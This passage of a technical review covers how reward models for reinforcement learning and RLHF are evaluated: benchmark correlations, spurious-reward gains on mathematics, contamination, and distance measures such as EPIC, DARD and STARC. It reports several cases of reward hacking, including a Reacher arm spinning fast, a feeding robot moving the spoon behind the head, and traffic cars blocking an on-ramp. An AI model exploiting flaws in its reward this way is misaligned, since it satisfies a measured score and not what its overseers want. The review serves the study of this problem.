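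The original RewardBench, an older benchmark, did worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. Researchers have since tried to build scores that predict these results better. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy predicted RLHF results only weakly, but a score based on both the verdicts and the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, reports a much higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks.

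These correlations are hard to compare because each depends on which reward models were included. A set that runs from very poor to very good will produce a high correlation even if the score can't separate the good ones. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the score could help someone avoid a bad reward model but could hardly help them choose among the 49.8 to 68.5 group.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

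The rise from 54.1 to about 60.3 may not show that the PPO reward models taught the language model anything, because some language models improve even with uninformative rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose almost as much as with correct rewards.

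Training used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The table shows the gains in percentage points after 300 training steps.

| Reward for an answer | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 1 if it is correct | 29.1 |
| 1 if it matches the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| 1 if it matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
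| 1 with a probability of one half, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| 1 if it puts something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

Pessimism can't be the cause, because the model trained online, writing new answers throughout, and no fixed dataset limited what it could learn. Setting every reward to zero offline turns IQL into cloning, which can produce a good policy. In GRPO, zero rewards leave the model unchanged, because every answer's reward equals the group's average and the gradient is zero. Of the trivial labels, only random rewards change the model, because they differ between answers.

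The effect depends strongly on the starting model. Wrong or random rewards almost never helped Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that use very little supervision. Both greatly improved Qwen models but often did not improve others. A researcher who tested either method only on Qwen could easily have credited the reward signal with an improvement that almost any signal would have produced.

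Why random rewards help is still disputed. Shao and colleagues first pointed to what they call code reasoning, in which the model works through a problem by writing Python code that it can't run. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. This shift can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added 11.5. The remaining 10 points or more must have come from higher accuracy on answers with code, answers without it, or both.

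Shao and colleagues did not establish the mechanism in the first version of their paper. In a February 2026 revision, they attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. The limit therefore restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. The effects of random rewards would otherwise cancel out on average, but with clipping they tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. If that behavior tends to produce correct answers, accuracy rises. Shao and colleagues add in the revised abstract that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

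A second explanation is that the model's training data contained the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

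Shao and colleagues' results on two yearly mathematics contests fit this explanation fairly well. On the 2024 contest, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 contest, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Memorised answers would explain why most of the gain disappeared, though results on such small contests are noisy.

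A third explanation is that a strong enough model improves under random rewards regardless of its family. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found gains on models other than Qwen and judged the clipping bias too small to carry a useful signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters. It trained a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In another test, two versions of the starting model received the same outputs and random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

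The explanations are compatible. Clipping could strengthen a habit that helps the model reason, or one that helps it recall answers. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

An evaluator can allow for the effect without knowing its cause by comparing each reward with a random one. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500, the correct reward beat the random one by 7.7 points, so information about correctness added roughly that much in this experiment. Rewarding the most common answer gained 27.1 points over the untrained model, but only 5.7 over the random reward.

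## Errors that a high return hides and faults that a low return misplaces

A policy trained offline can earn a high return even when its reward model has a gross error, as long as the error is limited to situations the dataset doesn't cover. Testing the same reward model with another dataset or learner may then lead to the opposite conclusion. A good reward model can also yield a low return because policy training failed, and an evaluator may wrongly blame the reward model.

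### A wrong reward in an unvisited room

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a row of three rooms and starts in the middle one. At each of ten steps, it can stay or move to a neighbouring room. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends in the right-hand room, where the dirt is, and 0 for any other step. In the recordings, the robot wanders between the middle and right-hand rooms and never enters the left-hand one. A reward model trained on comparisons from these recordings is correct for both recorded rooms, but it outputs 5 per step for the left-hand room because no comparison included that room.

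A pessimistic offline learner that values each step outside the data at −1 rates the three obvious plans as follows.

| Plan | True return | Return under the reward model | Value to the offline learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| go right and stay there | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| stay in the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| go left and stay there | 0 | 50 | −10 |

The offline learner goes right and earns 10, the best possible return. A learner that can explore in the simulator soon finds the left-hand room, where it collects 50 from the reward model and nothing from the true reward. In the earlier split of regret, neither reward error shows up offline, but the error along the learned policy is 50 online.

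This can happen even on a dataset where the reward labels affect what the learner does. With zero labels, going right ties with staying in the middle, and with negated labels the learner stays in the middle and earns 0. The score of 10 is therefore evidence that the reward model distinguishes the middle room from the right-hand one, though it provides no evidence about the left-hand room.

If we add one recording in which the robot goes left and stays there, relabelling gives each of its steps a reward of 5. Unless the learner also penalises rare transitions heavily, it goes left, and the score drops from 10 to 0 although the reward model has not changed.

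With real datasets, the return hides fewer errors than this example suggests, because the policy is trained on far more of the data than the reward model was. Zhou and Biyik's 68 comparisons cover at most 6,800 transitions, less than 1% of a typical D4RL dataset. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, and its mistakes there can lower the return, so only errors outside the whole dataset are certain to stay hidden.

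### Wrong features, good policies

A reward model can also give correct rewards throughout the data for the wrong reason. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. Both goals lead to the same behaviour and return in levels with the coin on the right.

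The grid-world reward model of Michaud and colleagues checked whether a goal was visible instead of whether the agent had reached one, yet policies trained on it earned almost the same returns as policies trained on the true reward. They found a similar shortcut in Atari games. They fitted reward models directly to the true rewards of expert play, which should be easier than learning from preferences, and blurred parts of the screen to see which parts affected the output. In Breakout, the ball's position mattered most. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most, because it changes at the same moment as the agent earns a point, whereas Breakout's display changes one step too late to be useful.

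They then hid the score and trained new policies. The last column below gives the return from the learned reward as a percentage of the return from the true reward.

| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as % of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58 |

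Hiding the score made the Seaquest model's outputs much noisier and left the Breakout model's outputs unchanged, yet the percentage rose in Seaquest and fell slightly in Breakout. Judged by return alone, the Seaquest model would seem to have improved when it had lost its main source of information. Michaud and colleagues give no spread for these returns, so the changes may be partly noise. It could also be a mistake to blame the Breakout reward model for a low return, since it relied on a sensible feature and still trained policies with less than 40% of the return.

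### Training a fresh policy on a finished reward model

In online reward learning, a policy usually trains alongside the reward model and supplies the behaviour for new comparisons. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this policy the sampler. They froze the finished reward model, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and measured the new policy's true return.

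On HalfCheetah, they learned each reward model from 2,000 comparisons and varied only how long the sampler trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each, so a single unlucky run can't explain the pattern. Longer training raised the sampler's return but lowered the return of the new policies. An evaluator who looked only at the sampler's return would therefore have preferred the reward models that were worst for training new policies.

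McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained sampler supplies mostly good behaviour for comparison, so the reward model learns little about mediocre behaviour or about how behaviour improves from bad to good, which is where a new policy has to start. In the 8-million-step run they examined, the compared segments clustered at high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range.

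A second experiment is closer to the example with the three rooms. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half, where the agent earns reward, from an outside half. The sampler mostly stays inside, so few comparisons involve the outside. McKinney and colleagues computed the new policy directly from the reward model rather than by trial and error, so a failed search could not explain a bad result. When the reward model was a single network, some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. These policies went to places outside where the network had assigned very high rewards.

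When the reward model was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The networks make different errors where they have little training data, so averaging shrinks the false peaks. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt5$, about 2.2. The sampler's return barely differed between the two kinds of reward model, so it could not be used to tell which kind was safe to reuse.

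These failures do not always occur. In a 10-by-10 grid, training the sampler for longer did not harm the new policies, even though the reward model drifted from the true reward on EPIC, Gleave and colleagues' distance measure. McKinney and colleagues also concede that someone who needs only a passable policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward model, but they argue that such a method learns a policy rather than a reward function.

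*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a more encouraging retraining test. The method starts from a hand-written reward formula that leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. In a traffic task, for example, the formula rewards a high average speed, so the automated cars block the on-ramp to keep other vehicles off the highway. The method learns a correction to the formula from preferences. In each round it trains a policy on the corrected reward, compares that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and updates the correction.

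Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the finished rewards, with three random seeds per task. The new policies were close to optimal in the traffic task and in two others, setting pandemic restrictions and dosing insulin. Training for longer than during the repair gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but much longer training eventually made the insulin policy worse. They advise training a new policy for about as long as during the repair.

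The comparisons may explain why these rewards survived retraining. In each round, the judge sees what a policy does when it optimises the current reward, so a false peak that attracts the policy soon appears in a comparison. The written formula also gives reasonable rewards in many states that no comparison covers. The insulin result fits this account, because a policy trained for longer can find states that no earlier round had reached.

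### What carries over to offline training

Michaud, McKinney, Hatgis-Kessell and their colleagues trained their policies online, where a policy can reach any state the simulator allows, so we can't infer from their results how often a reward model would fail offline. The results show that reward models can contain large errors outside their training comparisons, and that a policy with a high return may never encounter them. Both points apply to a reward model learned from a fixed dataset, where no later comparisons can correct it.

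The retraining test needs to be changed for offline training. A second offline policy trained on the same relabelled dataset with a new seed learns from the same labels as the first, so retraining measures the noise between seeds but doesn't show what the reward model outputs in the left-hand room. To test that, the new policy needs recordings from inside the room or a simulator in which it can go there.

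### Reward failure or optimiser failure

When a policy scores badly, the obvious check is to train the same learner on the same data with the true reward. If that policy fails too, the low score is not evidence against the reward model. For example, BEAR on maze2d-medium did worse than a random policy even with the true reward.

If training on the true reward produces a good policy and training on the learned reward produces a bad one, the reward model may be at fault, but its ranking of policies could still be correct. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every policy correctly and still be hard to learn from if its rewards barely differ between likely outputs. Computing the return of both policies under the reward model helps locate the fault. If the bad policy has the higher learned return, the optimiser worked and the reward model is wrong about which policy is better.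 If the good policy has the higher learned return, the optimiser failed to find a policy that scores better under the reward model. Offline, both policies are trained on the same recordings, so a lack of data doesn't explain that failure.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made both checks online in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In the second task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. They trained each reward model on 52,326 error-free comparisons and trained policies with three seeds. In each cell with two numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

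| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons (%) | Return under the learned reward | True return | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0 / 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3 / 99.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3 / 97.0 |

The reward models predicted held-out preferences well, but the policies trained on them were bad. In every task, the bad policy had a higher learned return than the good one, so the fault was in the reward models.

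Held-out accuracy did not reveal the error because the held-out comparisons resembled the training ones. Tien and colleagues produced all the trajectories by making an expert act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time. Many features separate skilled from clumsy behaviour in such data, including some unrelated to the task. In Reacher, the arm's speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward. The reward model gave a small bonus for speed, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast.

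The feeding task shows how an offline test could have hidden the error. In most recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimeters, with negative values behind it. In simplified form, the true reward includes $-|d|$, but the reward model learned something closer to $-d$. At 5 cm in front, both give −5. At 20 cm behind, the true reward is −20 but the learned reward is +20, so the robot moves the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head. If the spoon stayed in front of the mouth in every recording of an offline dataset, the two formulas would produce identical labels, and a learner that kept to the data would feed the patient properly.

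Making a policy cautious does not always hide such errors, though. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising online policies for leaving the reward model's training data, using a second learned network to measure how far they had strayed. The policies became even worse, because they could exploit the second network's errors as well.

In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid some of the information on which the preferences depended, such as where the food was. The policy trained on the learned reward then succeeded only 4.0% of the time, bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden succeeded 99.0% of the time. This check with the true reward shows that the first policy failed because the reward model lacked the information, not because the policy did.

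On HalfCheetah, the second check changes the verdict. The policy trained on the true reward earned 3,447 there.

| Comparisons | True return, policy trained on the learned reward | Learned return of that policy | Learned return of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,627 | 1,608 | 1,101 |
| 7,140 | 2,968 | 684 | 676 |
| 52,326 | 1,237 | 191 | 816 |

The largest set of comparisons led to the policy with the lowest true return, but its reward model ranks the policies correctly. It gives the good policy a return of 816 and the policy trained on it only 191, so the optimiser failed to find the better one. Tien and colleagues expect more careful tuning and longer training to fix this optimisation failure. With 780 comparisons, the learned return is higher for the worse policy, so the reward model is at fault. The check with the true reward could not have separated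 these cases, because it gives the same return of 3,447 in all three rows.

Neither check shows that a reward model is right everywhere. Ranking two policies correctly is a weak requirement, and the HalfCheetah reward is simple because it depends mainly on forward speed.

### Learned rewards that beat the true reward

A policy trained on a learned reward sometimes outscores one trained on the true reward. On button-press-topdown-wall, a Meta-World task in which a robot arm presses a button behind a wall, Choi and colleagues found that policies trained on LiRE's rewards succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for policies trained on the true reward. On kitchen-complete, the best of the five variants that Shin and colleagues tested scored 158.8, on a scale where training on the true reward gives a score of 100.

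Both groups take this as a sign that learned rewards can be easier to learn from. Choi and colleagues note that earlier work on preferences reported the same thing, and Shin and colleagues cite research in which rewards learned from preferences sped up training even when the true reward was available. But a noisy score or a weak baseline could also produce such a result, and the two cases turn out differently.

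Noise probably doesn't explain the 23-point gap on the button task. If the spreads that Choi and colleagues print are standard deviations over their six seeds, the gap's standard error is about 7 points. LiRE also beat the true reward on this task with only 100 labels, and it reached 81.5% with 1,000 labels instead of 500. With 500 labels, LiRE beat the true reward on only one other task of the eight, dial-turn, and that lead of less than 4 points could easily be chance.

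However, the baseline is weak. Its 56.3% success rate is the lowest that the true reward reached on any of the eight tasks, so a learned reward had more room to do better. The comparison also uses success rates, whereas the true reward scores every step, so a policy can succeed more often without getting a higher true return. On the three DeepMind Control Suite tasks, where Choi and colleagues reported returns, LiRE never beat the true reward. Its return was close on walker-walk (822 against 840) but less than half as high on humanoid-walk (104 against 251).

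LiRE's rewards may still be easier for IQL to use. Its linear score function spreads the rewards of the best segments further apart, and wider gaps make IQL favour the better actions more strongly. One could test this by stretching the upper range of the true reward in the same way and training IQL on the result. If success rose to about 80%, the advantage would come from the spacing of the rewards rather than from the preferences.

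The kitchen result is much weaker. The true reward earned only 0.3 there, so a score of 158.8 corresponds to a return of about 0.5. Zero rewards also earned 0.3, which is a score of at least 71 after allowing for rounding. The other four variants scored 48.5, 65.4, 79.6 and 105.0, and the average of all five is 91. With three seeds per variant and scores this spread out, the best of the five would look impressive fairly often by chance.

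The choice of algorithm matters even more. Shin and colleagues trained these policies with AWR, and a score of 100 is what AWR achieved with the true reward. BEAR earned 0.8 on the same data with the true reward, which would be more than 200 on this scale.

A score above 100 can be misleading on halfcheetah-expert. One variant averaged 176.4 there, compared with 100 for the true reward. On D4RL's scale, where the expert scores 100, that is a rise from about 6 to about 11. Shin and colleagues also report an interquartile mean of 127.3 for this variant. If both figures describe the same three runs, the middle run scored about 78, below the true reward, and the best run scored at least 373.

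Even a large and repeatable gain over training on the true reward would not show that a reward model closely resembles it. An exact copy of the true reward would produce the same labels and therefore, on average, the same policies, so it could only tie. A reliable gain means that the labels differ from the true reward in a way that helps the learner. The difference may be harmless, such as a change of scale or potential-based shaping, or it may be an error that happens to help with this algorithm and dataset. Either kind of difference is acceptable if the only goal is to get a robot to press this button, but anyone who wants to reuse the learned reward elsewhere needs to know which it is.

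## Measures that compare reward models without training a policy

An evaluator can also test a reward model's outputs directly, without training a policy, so a failed optimiser, a lucky seed or a helpful dataset can't affect the result. But the evaluator has to choose which transitions to test and what to compare the outputs with.

### Held-out preferences

The easiest test is to set aside some labelled comparisons and measure how often the reward model agrees with the judge (accuracy) or how much probability it assigns to the judge's choices (likelihood). Both measures need only labels, so they work where no true reward exists.

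The judge's mistakes limit both scores. If the judge mislabels 10% of pairs at random, even a perfect reward model has an expected accuracy of only 90%, and the best possible average log-likelihood is −0.33 instead of 0. The accuracy estimate is also less precise with fewer pairs. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 3,000 pairs and 2.3 with 300.

A larger problem is that the test covers only the kind of pairs in the sample. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model for a language model has to score the outputs the policy produces during training, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other outputs may be misleading. For an offline learner, pairs from the dataset are a reasonable sample, but they provide no evidence about behaviour that isn't in the dataset.

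In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy predicts regret in language models. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different fraction of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as attempts to learn it, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, they computed the share of the possible improvement in true score that optimising the learned reward achieved. If optimising the true reward raises the true score from 2 to 6, and optimising the learned reward raises it to 5, the share is 75%.

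The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, had almost no correlation with the outcome (0.17 and 0.06). Likelihood depends partly on calibration, so some differences in likelihood may not matter for the policy.

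Wen and colleagues also derive what accuracy would imply if a reward model were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, accuracy is 75% and, on average, half of any apparent gain is real, so an output that the model scores 2 points above the mean is truly about 1 point above it. With some of their reward models, however, the true score fell as optimisation went further, which independent normal noise would not cause. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has this more harmful kind of error.

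### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

If the true reward is available, the evaluator can compare the two functions themselves. Gleave and colleagues do this with the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which first removes potential-based shaping and then measures correlation, which ignores scale. The first step replaces each reward function $R$ with a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

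$S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn from distributions the evaluator chooses. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward. This lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so subtracting that average cancels the $\Phi(s)$ term. The average reward for leaving $s'$ cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ term in the same way, and the last average removes what remains.

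The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

For example, the earlier world with two states, A and B, had a shaped reward with $\gamma=0.9$, $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$. Suppose the random states are A or B with equal probability. Under the true reward, the average reward for leaving either state is 0.5. Under the shaped reward, it is 5 for leaving A, −5 for leaving B and 0 overall.

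| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical true reward | Canonical shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 − 4.5 + 5 = 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −10 + 4.5 + 5 = −0.5 |

The original rewards have a correlation of 0.71, which gives a distance of 0.38. The canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

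Random labels have an EPIC distance of about 0.71 from the true reward. For zero or constant labels, the canonical form is zero everywhere, so the correlation is undefined. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its EPIC distance, so EPIC can miss an error that matters in Hopper. Subtracting 10 from every reward leaves the distance at 0 but can make falling early the best plan. The evaluator can detect this error by including the state after a fall, with its reward fixed at zero, among the transitions.

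Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance implies a small regret. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward $R$, and $\hat\pi^*$ the best policy under the reward model. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi^*)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

$K$ depends on how well the evaluator's distribution covers the transitions the two policies make. If either policy makes some transition ten times as often as it occurs in that distribution, $K$ must be at least 10. Suppose $K$ is 10, every true reward is 1 or −1, and the discount is 0.99. A distance of 0.069, which one learned reward reached in a maze, then gives a regret bound of at least 1,100, although returns in this problem can differ by at most 200. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it would rarely guarantee low regret for a real reward model.

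The maze experiment is more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues computed each reward's distance from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of both. They then trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
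|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| fitted to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

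EPIC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order with all three sets of transitions, and clearly separates the two that trained good policies from the two that did not. It also does this for the second maze, where a policy trained in the first would run into the wall.

Mirage, the reward with the false peak, has the smallest distance of the five rewards under both the random policy and the expert. Only the mixture of policies reached the peak often enough to reveal the problem. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but an evaluator who doesn't know where the errors are can't be sure the coverage is broad enough.

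### DARD: compare only possible transitions

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it includes steps that cannot happen. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward model isn't trained on such steps, so its outputs for them are arbitrary, but they still affect the canonical reward of ordinary steps.

Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics:

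$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$S'$ is now a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that could follow $s'$. The step from $S'$ to $S''$ in the last term can still be slightly unrealistic, but the two states are usually close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

To test the idea, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and returns random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent must avoid bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. Policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on the shaped reward.

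EPIC could rank learned rewards in the wrong order. The table shows two learned rewards for the Reacher arm, with distances computed on transitions from a random policy.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | DARD, learned dynamics | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fitted to shaped true rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 82.3 |
| learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 32.8 |

DARD ranks the two reward models correctly, but their distances are close together while the returns of the policies trained on them are far apart. In the task with the balls, policies trained on a reward model at a distance of 0.110 had higher returns than those trained on the true reward (10.8 against 9.6). A DARD distance may help rank reward models within one task, but no single cut-off would work for both tasks.

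DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay the same. An evaluator with only offline data can fit a dynamics model to the recordings, but that model may be wrong in the same unrecorded situations as the reward model. DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as they do in some robot tasks with short time steps. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in a version of the maze that EPIC handled well. It might affect D4RL's walking robots too.

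### STARC: bounds from both sides

EPIC's theorem limits regret from above, while DARD comes with no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which bound regret from above and below. A STARC distance puts both reward functions into a canonical form, divides each by its size, and measures how far apart they are. One suitable canonical form is

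$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as a random one. In the world with states A and B, a random policy gives the same canonical rewards as EPIC did. Averaging over next states also removes differences that don't affect any decision. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, earning 1 for A and 0 for B has the same expected reward as earning 0 for A and 1 for B.

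Write $d$ for the distance between the true reward and the reward model, and $\hat J$ for return under the model. Whenever the model ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

There also always exist two policies with $\hat J(\pi_2)\ge\hat J(\pi_1)$ for which

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\ge L\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

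$U$ and $L$ are positive constants that do not depend on the two rewards. The first bound means that a reward model at a small distance from the true reward cannot rank a policy above one with a much higher true return. The second means that a model at a large distance must do so for some pair of policies. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

EPIC lacks the second guarantee. Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance and still rank policies identically in every environment. They also object that EPIC's upper bound depends on the size of the rewards. Rewards can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return, and the bound then allows a loss as large as the gap between the best and worst policies.

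Gleave and colleagues argued that no reward distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, all policies earn the same return and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this objection because it accounts for the environment's dynamics and assigns a distance of zero between any two such rewards in that environment.

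Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random worlds with 32 states and 4 actions. The distances' correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. The choice of norms (the formulas for size and distance) can matter more than the choice between these methods. Other norms raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one combination lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

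Continuous tasks are harder because the evaluator has to estimate the distance from samples. In Reacher, the estimated distance for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. These estimates put the rewards in the right order, but they can't be read as absolute measures of error.

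Even an exact distance needs careful interpretation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it ranges from 0 to 1, and says almost all reward functions are close to 0.5 apart. Geometry suggests that unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, as with EPIC. By either figure, a reward model at a distance of 0.5 would be far from good.

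### Low average error, high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) warns against relying on a small average error on the data instead of these distances, because low training error does not guarantee low regret.

A reward model can have a small average error on the data and still lead to a policy with low true return. In the cleaning robot example, the reward model is wrong only in the left-hand room, by 5 per step. If 0.1% of the recorded steps end there, the average error on the data is only 0.005, but a robot that optimises the reward model still goes left and loses all 10 points of true return.

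A smaller error would have prevented this. The robot prefers the left-hand room only if the model outputs more than 1 there, which requires an average error of more than 0.001. So if the data covers every room, a low enough error guarantees good behaviour, but how low it must be depends on the least-visited room's share of the data. For any fixed error, a dataset could contain so few steps in the left-hand room that the model could be badly wrong there.

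More generally, let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average absolute error on the data. If a policy makes no transition more than $K$ times as often as the data does, the model's average error per step under that policy is at most $K\epsilon$. If this holds for both the best policy and the policy optimal under the reward model, the regret over $H$ steps is at most $2HK\epsilon$. The policy that goes left has a $K$ of about 1,000, so the bound is useless for it.

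A learner that stays close to the data can therefore avoid the problem, but only if it limits how often it makes rare transitions. With $K$ capped at 10, the robot could spend at most 1% of its steps in the left-hand room, and the reward error over ten steps would be at most 0.5. A learner that only avoids unrecorded transitions can still have the problem, because the data includes the left-hand room.

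Similarly, in the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, the greedy policy fails no matter how many comparisons the learner collects. The estimated reward still converges to the true reward if one measures the error only in the directions that the comparisons cover. Pessimism helps if the comparisons cover good behaviour, because the pessimistic policy's regret is at most the estimation error multiplied by a factor that grows as coverage of the best policy worsens.

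### What the measures need and what they predict

| Measure | Needs the true reward | Needs the dynamics | Guarantee about regret |
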